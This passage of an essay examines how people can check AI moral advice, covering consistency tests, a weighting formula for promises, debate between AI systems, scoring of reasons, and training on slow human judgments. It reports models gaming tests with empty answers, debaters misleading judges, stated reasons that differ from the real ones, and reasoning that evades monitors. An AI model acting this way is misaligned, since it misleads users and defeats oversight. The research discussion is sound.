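| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

The apps gave the same result on all three attempts in 91% of cases, so this is mostly a stable pattern rather than noise. The gaps between the columns mean a published score may not describe the product an asker uses. Klem and Peters couldn't determine which features of the apps caused the gaps.

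### Principles, cases and weights

Models can also fail to apply a principle consistently from one case to the next. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) questioned three small open models about variations on the same scenario from the standpoint of a single ethical school, such as utilitarianism. They translated the replies into logical statements and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. Larger models may do better, and the translation into logic may make some differences of emphasis look like contradictions.

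Models that fail these checks may still identify most of what matters in a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar had models list the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover. Across 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models included 84% to 89% of the points human philosophers had listed. But an AI can know that both the promise and the job matter without knowing how much weight to give each.

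Suppose an answerer decides whether to break a promise by calculating a score:

score = *w* × benefit − (1 − *w*) × breach

The benefit is how much good would come from breaking the promise, and the breach is how serious it would be to break it. The weight *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much benefits count compared with promises. The answerer recommends breaking the promise if the score is positive and keeping it if the score is negative. For the care-home question, set both the benefit and the breach at 10. Two answerers with different weights then get:

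- *w* = 0.7: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4, so break the promise
- *w* = 0.3: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so keep it

Both answerers pass every check. Rewording the question, reordering the options, swapping the narrator and changing the day of the week do not change the numbers, so each answerer gives the same answer every time. Each ranks options by a numerical score, so its preferences are transitive. Each applies its principle in every case. Yet they give opposite advice, so at most one of them can match the ideal judge's verdict.

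The two answerers agree in clear cases. Each recommends breaking a promise whenever the benefit divided by the breach is more than (1 − *w*)/*w*, which is about 0.43 for the first answerer and 2.33 for the second. Both would break a lunch date to save a life and keep a solemn promise that is slightly inconvenient. They disagree only when the ratio is between 0.43 and 2.33, where the considerations are fairly evenly matched and people are most likely to want advice.

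Consistency restricts an answerer that has preferences about outcomes, because using the same *w* for everyone means it must sometimes give answers that go against those preferences. But an AI that simply prefers people to keep their promises can choose a low *w* once and never contradict itself.

### How much a pass is worth

An asker can calculate how much to trust an AI that passes all six checks. Suppose that before testing it, they think there is a 40% chance that it is coherent with the right weights, a 30% chance that it is coherent with the wrong weights, and a 30% chance that it is careless, meaning that accidents of wording affect its answers. Assume that a coherent AI always passes, and that a careless one passes each check 70% of the time, independently of the others. A careless AI therefore has a 0.7⁶, or about 12%, chance of passing all six.

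| Kind of answerer | Probability before | Chance of passing all six | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, right weights | 40% | 100% | 54% |
| Coherent, wrong weights | 30% | 100% | 41% |
| Careless | 30% | 12% | 5% |

Passing the consistency check is strong evidence that the AI isn't careless, but no evidence about whether its weights are right, because a coherent AI was certain to pass either way. The odds that a coherent AI has the right weights rather than the wrong ones were 4 to 3 before the test, and the test doesn't change them. Even if the AI passed a thousand more checks, the probability that its weights are right would not rise above 57%.

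### When correct answers may not fit together

The transitivity and principle checks assume that correct answers to different questions form a coherent set. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025, *Philosophy & Technology*) gives reasons to doubt this in ethics. Factual truths support one another. For example, if New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so denying one contradicts the other. Queloz quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that a "relatively simple web of truth" would help models overcome errors in their training data.

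Queloz draws on *value pluralism*, a view associated with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists hold that there are several distinct values, that these often conflict, and that no common scale or general rule settles the conflicts. Truths about what people ought to do may therefore not form a system. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false. But it may be true both that the care-home asker ought to keep the promise and that they ought to keep the job. Whichever they choose, the other obligation remains as regret, and perhaps as a reason to apologise or make amends.

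A developer who rewarded consistency could therefore train an AI to discard one of two true claims. Queloz makes this criticism of a project that extracted moral requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency. Nokhiz and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a model must be coherent before anyone can align it with human values. A pluralist would also object to the formula with *w*, because it measures benefits and broken promises on a single scale.

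Pluralism complicates the transitivity check. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Queloz discusses, argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. Suppose a care home and full-time care by the asker are on a par. If the home lowers its fees slightly, it becomes a better option than it was, but perhaps still not better than full-time care. An AI could then correctly say that full-time care is on a par with the home at either price, and also that the home is better at the lower price. A check that treated "on a par" as "equal" would record a contradiction.

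The objection is much weaker against checks that ask the same question twice. Even if pluralists are right, an AI that recommends the move when the question is worded one way and opposes it when it is worded another has made a mistake about what to do. The verdict might be that both obligations are real and that the job matters more here, and an AI can say that under either wording. The objection is stronger against the principle check, because a promise to a father and a promise to a business partner might deserve different weights for reasons that no general principle captures. An AI that gave the right answer in both cases could then fail the check, while one that applied the same rule to both would pass.

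### Starting from secure verdicts

Coherence is more useful when people are already sure of some answers. For factual questions, Queloz gives the example of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Their accounts fit together but will probably contradict something the detective has established independently, which makes the whole story suspect. Similarly, moral verdicts that people are already sure of can expose an answerer that is coherent but mistaken.

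Suppose someone promised a dying friend to look after the friend's dog, and now wants to give it away because holidays would be easier. The benefit is 3, the breach is 6, and people are certain that the promise should stand. The answerer with *w* = 0.7 scores this 2.1 − 1.8 = +0.3 and recommends giving the dog away, so its weight must be wrong. Since it used the same weight for the care-home question, the asker has a reason to distrust its advice about their father too. The answerer with *w* = 0.3 gets −3.3 and recommends keeping the promise, so this case does not rule out its weight.

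Each secure verdict rules out some weights. A verdict to keep a promise rules out every *w* above breach/(benefit + breach), which is two-thirds in the case of the dog, and a verdict to break a promise rules out every *w* below that fraction. Enough secure verdicts of both kinds would leave only a narrow range of weights, and that range would answer many hard questions.

People tend to be sure about lopsided cases, which rule out few weights. If breaking a lunch date to take an injured stranger to hospital has a benefit of 10 and a breach of 1, the verdict rules out only weights below 0.09. Telling 0.3 from 0.7 takes a secure verdict on a case where those two answerers disagree, and people find those cases hard. An answerer can also keep its weight by rescoring the case. If the AI with *w* = 0.7 scores abandoning the dog as a breach of 8 instead of 6, the score becomes −0.3. The AI then gives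 the right answer about the dog without changing its advice about the father. And if pluralists are right, the weight that suits a promise about a dog may not suit a promise to a parent.

Secure verdicts are most useful when there are many of them, they involve situations like the asker's, and someone fixes the scores before seeing the AI's answers. Under those conditions, the reply to Queloz is good. Some combinations of moral answers can be much less plausible than others even if the correct answers don't form a perfect system.

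### Training a model to pass

All of these calculations assume that nobody has prepared the answerer for the checks, but developers can do so. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash's own replies to train it to respond to a prompt the same way with or without an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question. The method made the model less sycophantic, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends it to more of a model's internal components.

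This kind of training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can make an AI consistently wrong. Suppose an ideal judge would have the asker move their father. Before the training, an AI says to keep him at home when the asker puts the question plainly, but to move him when the asker hints at wanting to. Training it to give its plain answer both times would make it wrong both times. The training improves accuracy only if the AI's answers to plain questions are right more often than its answers to loaded ones. That is plausible when the loaded questions contain flattery or pressure, but no one can confirm it without knowing some correct answers.

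Cheng and colleagues ran experiments that come close to a real version of the two-weights example. They trained four models, each to favour a different value (honesty, responsibility, self-expression or trust). All four became less likely to clear both sides of a conflict, and the model trained on responsibility did best, at 23%. The test rewarded each model for having a stable priority, whichever value that was.

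Models can also pass by giving useless answers. Two of the other models that Cheng and colleagues trained got a perfect score of zero on the two-sided test, but they gave no verdict on most of the prompts. A model that blamed every narrator would also get a perfect score. A model that decided by coin toss would clear both sides 25% of the time, close to GPT-5's 22%.

ELEPHANT has three further measures, which count replies that validate the user's feelings, hedge, or accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026) describes replies written to score as low as possible on all three. These replies passed the three measures and a separate test for sycophancy, but most failed an assessment of whether they gave the user an appropriate amount of validation.

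An answerer that knows about the checks can do something similar without special training. If it recognises two questions as a pair, it can make its answers to them match and decide everything else as before. Asking the questions in separate conversations keeps it from seeing its earlier reply, but it can still prepare a fixed rule for questions that look like tests.

Preparation of either kind makes a pass less informative. Suppose it raises a careless answerer's chance of passing each check from 70% to 98%. The careless answerer would then pass all six about 89% of the time. After six passes, an asker who began with 40% confidence that the AI had the right weights should have about 41% confidence, compared with 54% without the preparation.

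Testers can recover some of the lost evidence by keeping certain kinds of check out of training, because success on one kind is a poor guide to success on another. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the verdicts on 37.9% of dilemmas stayed the same after surface edits but changed when the viewpoint changed. A developer who had trained a model on reworded questions could therefore test it by changing the narrator. That might catch an AI that had learned only to ignore wording, but an AI that consistently gave the wrong weight to considerations such as promises would pass the new test as easily as the old ones. To detect that error, someone would have to question its reasons for giving promises the weight it does.

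## What cross-examination and debate show

*Cross-examination* means questioning an answerer about the reasons for its answer, or having a rival question it. Suppose the AI tells the care-home asker to move their father. It explains that he needs care day and night and that a nurse would cost more than the asker earns, so the asker would have to give up their job to keep the promise. It adds that the children's security matters more than the promise. This answer contains factual claims, an inference from them, and a *weighting*, a judgment about how much one consideration counts against another.

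### Taking an answer apart

| Part of the answer | What it is | What the asker can do |
|---|---|---|
| He needs care day and night | Factual claim | Ask for the source, then ask his doctor |
| A nurse would cost more than the asker earns | Factual claim | Get quotes from agencies |
| So keeping the promise means giving up the job | Inference | Look for an option it leaves out |
| The children's security matters more than the promise | Weighting | Find out how strong it is and what it rests on |

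The asker can test the factual claims without settling any moral question. The inference takes more thought, because it can fail even if both claims are true. For example, the sister who opposes the move might share the care. A false claim or a gap in the logic removes the support the AI offered for its recommendation, but it doesn't prove the recommendation wrong, since there may be better reasons for it.

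Questioning can also reveal the weighting, sometimes quite exactly. The asker can lower the stakes step by step, supposing that the job pays for the children's home, then only for their music lessons, then only for a holiday, and note where the AI switches to keeping the promise. An answerer that follows the formula with weight *w* switches when the benefit divided by the breach equals (1 − *w*)/*w*. If it switches at a ratio of *r*, then:

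*w* = 1/(1 + *r*)

An AI that switches when the benefit is half the breach has a weight of about 0.67. The asker now knows this weight, which the original answer left out, but not whether it is the right one.

The asker can ask the AI why it gives the promise so little weight. It might reply that promises count for less when circumstances change. Whether circumstances have changed is a factual question, but how much a change weakens a promise is another weighting. If the asker questions that weighting too, the AI will probably offer a third. Eventually the AI will run out of reasons, and the asker will have to accept or reject a weighting that nothing else supports.

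Questioning can raise the asker's confidence only so far. Suppose the asker is again 70% confident in the answerer, and so expects 30 wrong answers in 100. Suppose also that 18 of those 30 rest on a false claim or a bad inference, and the other 12 are wrong only in their weighting. If questioning catches all 18 and never leads the asker to reject a correct answer, 82 answers remain, and 70 of them are right. The asker's confidence rises from 70% to about 85%, which is a worthwhile gain. But more questions of this sort can't raise it further, because the other 12 wrong answers contain no mistake that sources or logic would reveal.

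### How AI debate works

Askers often don't know which questions to ask. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that a second AI, as capable as the one giving the answer, should look for the weak points. Their basic game has five steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
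5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and a developer trains both to win.

Once the systems are trained, the developer can stop after step 2, because a system trained against a capable critic should open with an answer that survives criticism.

In the paper's example, someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The complete case for Bali would cover the weather, the cost, the flights and every possible reply. The judge sees only one line of argument, but Alice chose the objection she thought strongest, so its failure is evidence that her other objections would have failed too.

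The narrowing is easier to see in a dispute about numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so Bob asks Alice for separate totals below and above 500,000. If the two don't add up to 80,000, the judge will see the mistake. If they do, at least one of them is false, and Bob picks a half with a false total and asks Alice to split it again. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

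Irving and colleagues generalize this with an analogy from the theory of computation. They replace the human with a procedure H that can do only fairly quick calculations. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins if she has a statement *x* such that H rules for her whatever *y* Bob says in reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Longer debates add statements to the formula. With enough statements and perfect play on both sides, H can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games and is thought to go far beyond what H could solve alone. In practice, the hope depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish this for real people and questions.

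In some early trials, lying was easier than this suggests. A dishonest debater can use a vague phrase and change its meaning under attack. For example, Alice might say that the promise "no longer applies". When Bob shows that the father never released the asker from it, she can claim she only meant that circumstances had changed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a remedy in which Bob can question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate while the judge watches. That copy doesn't know which meaning Bob plans to attack, so it can't choose the safe one. Another trick is harder to stop. Researchers found in 2020 that a debater could defend a false answer with an argument so long and tangled that its honest opponent had no short rebuttal, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts.

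### When the last claim is a value judgment

H comes last in the formula, and the mathematics shows that ideal debaters will find the answer H supports. But it takes H's rulings on the final statements as given, which is harmless if the last statement is that a certain number is prime.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate the care-home question. Bob, who argues for keeping the promise, says that the asker could work part-time and hire a nurse. Alice replies that the nurse would cost more than the part-time wage, and the judge confirms this from an agency's price list. Bob then accepts all of Alice's facts but says that a solemn promise to a parent outweighs a job, and Alice disagrees. The debate has narrowed the dispute to one claim, as it is meant to, but the judge has nothing to check that claim against. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if no one ever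 reveals the coin. Weighing a promise against a job is a harder case, because there is no equivalent of the coin that someone could reveal.

The judge can still pick a winner, but will pick the answer they find more persuasive. This person is a *proxy judge*, a real person whose judgment stands in for the ideal judge's verdict. Training teaches the systems to give D(*q*), the answer that wins before the proxy judge. That answer is correct only if D(*q*) = J\*(*q*), and nothing in the game tests whether the two are equal.

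A proxy judge who has heard both sides may still be much better than one who hasn't. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe a goal close to the ideal-judge standard. They want the answer a person would give after learning of their own biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Debate is meant to bring a real person closer to that answer. A biased judge who is willing to change might reach a fair conclusion once a debater points out the bias.

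Irving and Askell added that debate could also make a judge's conclusions worse. If a judge welcomes claims that support a prejudice, a system trained to win will supply them. For example, a judge who thinks daughters owe their parents more care than sons do might side with Bob because he keeps mentioning that the asker is a daughter. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves the conclusions of judges above some threshold and worsens those of judges below it, but they didn't know which side most people are on.

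Researchers can't easily test whether debate leads to correct answers on moral questions because, like the asker, they have no source of truth to check the answers against. If they had one, they could train an AI on it directly. Irving and Askell write that without one there is "no way to measure whether debate produced the correct answer". They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge doesn't, then moving gradually towards questions about values.

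In one informal trial, two debaters argued about a point in theoretical computer science with a known answer, and the lay judge sided with the one who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

Irving and Askell also suggest an experiment for cases where people know only part of the truth. In an earlier study, researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, and employers responded to otherwise identical résumés at different rates depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. No one knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could test whether debate makes the name less likely to influence judges. A similar test for the care-home question could show whether judges stop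 treating daughters and sons differently, but not whether they give the promise the right weight.

### Experiments with known answers

Early experiments gave mixed results. A 2022 study found that debate didn't make judges more accurate, while a 2023 study found that it did on a set of reading-comprehension questions. Several teams ran larger tests in 2024. In one, judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that training models to win debates also made judges more accurate.

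More recent experiments have used harder or more contested questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing prior beliefs judged debates about COVID-19. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) excluded judges who already knew the answers. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this second gain was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges varied. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could also be due to chance.

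Changing the rules of debate may help more than improving the debaters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed. Non-expert AI judges then reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. If two AIs told the care-home asker that they agreed on the facts and differed only about the weight of a promise, the asker would have much less to work out, though no one could tell the asker which AI was right.

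Developers can also use debate to decide which answers to reward in training, the subject of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). The paper describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but the success rate fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

All the percentages in these studies come from questions with ground truth. Many people disagreed about the COVID-19 claims, but the researchers could still mark each judgment right or wrong. The experiments support using debate to test the factual claims and inferences in a moral answer, but they don't show that debate helps judges weigh competing considerations better.

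Even the factual part needs care, because a debater can mislead a judge with true evidence by choosing how to frame it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns. Suppose 40% of new residents are content after a month. Alice can say that many residents settle in within weeks, and Bob can say that most are still unhappy a month later. The judge can confirm both statements and may still come away with the impression given by whoever spoke last.

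### Rivals that share a bias

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on subjective questions, including moral ones. Neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to consult, so the study looked at persuasion instead of accuracy. Models argued more persuasively for positions they already held.

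This matters because the two debaters are usually alike, since the standard way to train a debater is to have a model argue against a copy of itself. If the model gives promises too little weight, its copy does too. In the original game each system picks its own answer, so both might tell the asker to move their father, leaving no dispute to judge. A developer can prevent this by assigning the sides. But if Carro and colleagues are right, the copy assigned to defend the promise will argue less well than its opponent, and a judge who would have been undecided between two equally good cases will lean towards the view that both copies share.

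Two similar systems may also overlook the same consideration. Adult children have probably written far more about putting a parent in a home than residents have written about living in one. A model trained on this text might describe guilt and money in detail and say little about what the father would lose. Bob can't raise a point that never occurs to him, and the judge won't know that it is missing. Debaters from different developers are less likely to overlook the same things, but even models from different developers tended to make the same mistakes about American social norms, and a debater is less likely to expose an error that it shares with its opponent.

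### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

Most tests of AI morality still grade the final answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 compared models' judgments with some reference answer, such as a crowd's opinion or an expert's. Only 33 had models justify their judgments. The paper argues that comparing judgments with a reference answer is a poor fit for questions on which reasonable people disagree, and that researchers should pay more attention to the quality of reasoning.

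*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of that kind. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging a model's reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. For the care-home question, a criterion might be that the reasoning addresses whether the father would release the asker from the promise. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, so a model gains points for doing something important and loses them for doing something harmful. A language model marks the reasoning.

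MoReBench measures the quality of an AI's reasons, not whether its verdicts are correct. To check this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance. It is sensible for such a test to score both sides alike, but it means that an AI can get an excellent score while giving the asker the wrong advice.

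The 14 models tested in 2025 met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those on logically integrating the different considerations. Zhu and Lazar dispute the low scores. They used another model to review the criteria and found that 44% were too specific by MoReBench's own rules, often because they required a point to be made in a particular way. When they rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry instead that the test can be too generous, because a model may earn points for listing considerations that play no part in its conclusion. For example, an AI could mention the promise, the job, the children and the father's fear without letting any of them affect its recommendation.

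Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, came closer to a real cross-examination. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas without a clearly preferable answer, and proceeded in four phases:

1. The model gives its verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced beforehand from the justification it presents to the reader.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences, and adapts a standard list of critical questions for that type to the dilemma.
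3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score the answers on whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give enough support for the conclusion.

If the care-home AI argued from consequences, it might have to say how likely the family is to lose its home, what evidence it has, and whether moving the father would have bad consequences too. If it argued that promises are binding, it would face different questions. Neither the type of argument nor the verdict affects the score, so the study measures how well a model can defend its answer, not whether the answer is right.

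About 18% of the 6,778 scored defences failed on at least one measure, and two models accounted for two-thirds of those failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55% of its defences and Llama 3.3 in 51%, while GPT-5.4 failed in 1%. In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges and wrote all the questions, so an independent panel might rank the models differently.

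The models rarely contradicted themselves or said anything irrelevant. When they failed, it was usually because they hedged with "might" and "could" without giving the conclusion enough support. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish evasion from a reasonable concession. For example, if the asker points out that the father has never visited the home and the AI replies "then take him to see it before you decide", the AI has weakened its original advice but probably improved it.

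The test catches answers that contradict themselves or rest on false premises, and no asker should rely on such answers. But the two answerers with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could both pass this test too, even though they give opposite advice.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An AI may also defend its answer well with reasons other than the ones that led to it. The cousin who hopes to inherit the house might give excellent reasons for moving the father into a home, all of them true, but would still have found reasons against the move if inheriting the house had depended on stopping it.

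Julia Haas and colleagues discussed the AI version of this problem in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, they distinguish moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Language models have learned from many moral discussions, so they can perform well on familiar dilemmas without being competent. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

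Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on dilemmas they can't have read about, and changing details that should or shouldn't matter. One example is a case of artificial insemination in which a father would become his own half-brother. Henselmans and colleagues instead asked models critical questions, reasoning that a mere facsimile of moral reasoning should collapse under them. The models mostly didn't collapse, so the researchers reject the strongest form of the worry for the dilemmas they used. But this shows only that models can defend their answers. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, all six models could argue for either side of a question at close to full strength, so a convincing defence is weak evidence of what produced the answer.

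Several experiments have found gaps between the reasons a model states and the process behind its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tampered with models' written reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, to see whether the final answers changed. If an answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it. More capable models tended to depend less on their written reasoning.

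Studies of moral questions give similar evidence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a much less developed stage of moral thinking. In the argumentation study, every model's justification used a different type of argument from its earlier reasoning on at least 20% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models switch to consequences because these are easier to defend in a short reply. An asker who read only the reply would misjudge what the AI had considered. The earlier reasoning was also slightly better defended than the justification, but askers often can't see it, because GPT-5.4's developer encrypts it and other companies show only a summary.

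Reading the reasoning may also become less useful over time. Korbak and colleagues (2025) called it a new but fragile opportunity for overseeing AI. Henselmans and colleagues point out that developers increasingly encrypt the reasoning, and that the summaries they provide instead can misrepresent it. Even readable reasoning may mislead people. Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow kinds of malicious behaviour and found that the models' reasoning sometimes revealed plans to deceive but also included harmless-sounding explanations that got past monitoring.

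Askers can test a stated reason themselves. If the AI says the job decides the matter, they can describe the situation again in a new conversation, changing only the job so that it is secure. If the AI still recommends the move, the job wasn't essential to its advice. The AI may have had a second good reason, or the reason it stated may have played no part in the recommendation. If the recommendation changes, the job evidently made some difference, though the AI could still be giving it far too much weight.

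### Reasons the asker can use

An argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. If the cousin points out that the father can no longer climb the stairs in his house, the asker can check this whatever the cousin's motives are. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues make this point about AI in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), and conclude that a system can offer sound moral reasoning without being a moral agent. The AI's hidden motives matter when the asker has to take something on trust, such as the weight given to each consideration or the assumption that the AI has left out nothing important.

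This suggests that askers could instead take an AI's reasons and make the judgment themselves. Some philosophers think this matters more than getting the right verdict from someone else. In a 2009 article on moral testimony (believing a moral claim because someone says so), Alison Hills described a woman named Eleanor whose reliable friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes the friend and may well know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills argued that people should aim for understanding in ethics. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words, work out what to do in similar cases, and do the right thing for the right reasons.

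The care-home asker would benefit in all these ways. Telling a frightened father that "the AI said that an ideal judge would approve" explains little. An asker who understands the reasons can tell him what they weighed and why, and can reconsider if the job disappears next year. Galatolo and colleagues favour AI assistants that support a person's deliberation in this way rather than replacing it. They also mention the concern that people who hand their moral decisions to a machine will lose the ability to make them.

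This is a good defence of asking for reasons, and it makes the verification gap less important for people who mainly want help with thinking, but it doesn't remove the gap. On Hills's account, nobody can understand why a false moral claim is true, so an asker who follows a persuasive but mistaken argument only seems to understand. An answerer can also steer the asker by choosing which reasons to present. And some people don't want to deliberate. Several of the dementia caregivers were deeply relieved when a professional decided for them, and it would be harsh to tell them they should have valued understanding more.

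Debate has an advantage over a single adviser for askers who want to decide for themselves, because each side has an incentive to supply what the other leaves out. These askers could read the whole exchange without finding out who won, check the facts that both sides rely on, and visit the home with their father before deciding. Their decision would be a slow judgment that someone can record, unlike the ideal judge's verdict.

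## Training on slow judgments that people actually make

A developer can't train an AI on the ideal judge's verdicts, but it can train one to predict slow judgments. It pays real people to think about some normative questions for a long time, records their conclusions, and rewards the AI for giving the same answers. These people are a proxy for the ideal judge, but their conclusions are ground truth only about what they themselves would decide. Evans's 2017 slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, define the target as the judgment a person called Alice would reach after about five days of thought and research.

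The main obstacle is the time that slow judgments take. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that worked with Evans, estimates that a single one could take five hours. Quick ratings take much less time, but they measure something else. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews evidence that people's judgments in the moment differ systematically from the ones they make after reflecting or living with the consequences. The care-home asker might give a soothing answer five stars and regret it after visiting the home. Evans expects that a system trained on signals that are quick to collect would at first do well when measured against slow judgments but eventually drift away from them.

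### Grading one answer in a hundred

Suppose an AI answers 10,000 questions as hard as the care-home one. If people spent 20 hours on each, they would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full-time for a year. Random sampling makes this affordable:

1. The AI answers all 10,000 questions.
2. The developer draws 100 of them at random.
3. People spend 20 hours on each of the 100, without seeing the AI's answers.
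4. The developer grades the AI's 100 answers against the people's conclusions and uses the grades in training.

This takes 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Every answer still gets graded in expectation. Let *L* be the penalty that an answer would receive if people deliberated on it. Each answer has a 1% chance of selection, so the developer multiplies the penalties it hands out by 100:

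expected penalty = 0.01 × 100 × *L* = *L*

On average, the AI therefore has the same incentive as if people had deliberated on all 10,000 questions. The order of the steps is essential because an AI that could tell which 100 questions the developer would draw could match the panel on those and favour its own preferences on the other 9,900.

Christiano describes this arrangement in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Whenever a machine needs guidance, it consults a person with a small probability, perhaps 1 in 100,000, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. Because consultations are so rare, each can take a lot of time, and the person can reply long after the decision. A whole democracy could even replace the person. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* identifies the same method in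 a proposed design for question-answering AIs.

The questions in the sample have to resemble the ones people ask. In Arbital's essay on considered judgment, Christiano points out that nearly all randomly generated questions are nonsense, so a machine could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still get every real question wrong. He proposes having the machine predict which questions will come up and training it on those. A developer whose AI already has users can sample from their questions.

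A sample of 100 questions also leaves much unknown. If the AI matches the panel on 80 of them, its match rate for all 10,000 is probably between 72% and 88%. A fault that affects only ten of the 10,000 questions has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample. The biased AI changed 25 answers in 1,000, so only two or three of its changed answers would be graded. That is too few to reveal the bias in any single round of training, though the penalties would add up over many rounds.

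### An early experiment

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried a small version of this with judgments that took minutes. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions required rough estimates without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true, and people could search the web. People gave a probability for each question three times. On the estimation questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

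The algorithms had to predict the slow judgments. Let *h*(*q*, *u*) be the probability that person *u* gives to question *q* after the longest period, ĥ(*q*, *u*) the algorithm's prediction of it, and *T* the set of question-person pairs in the test. The aim was to minimise the mean squared error:

(1/|*T*|) × Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*) − ĥ(*q*, *u*)]²

If someone settles on 90% and the algorithm predicted 60%, that pair contributes 0.3², or 0.09.

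| Method of prediction | Error on estimation | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm after removing 97% of slow judgments from training | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Assume everyone gives the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The best algorithm reduced the error on estimation questions by about 29% compared with always guessing 50%. But it worked by pooling other people's judgments of the same question, and it ignored the wording of the question and who was answering. It could not have predicted anything about a question nobody had considered, as an AI adviser has to.

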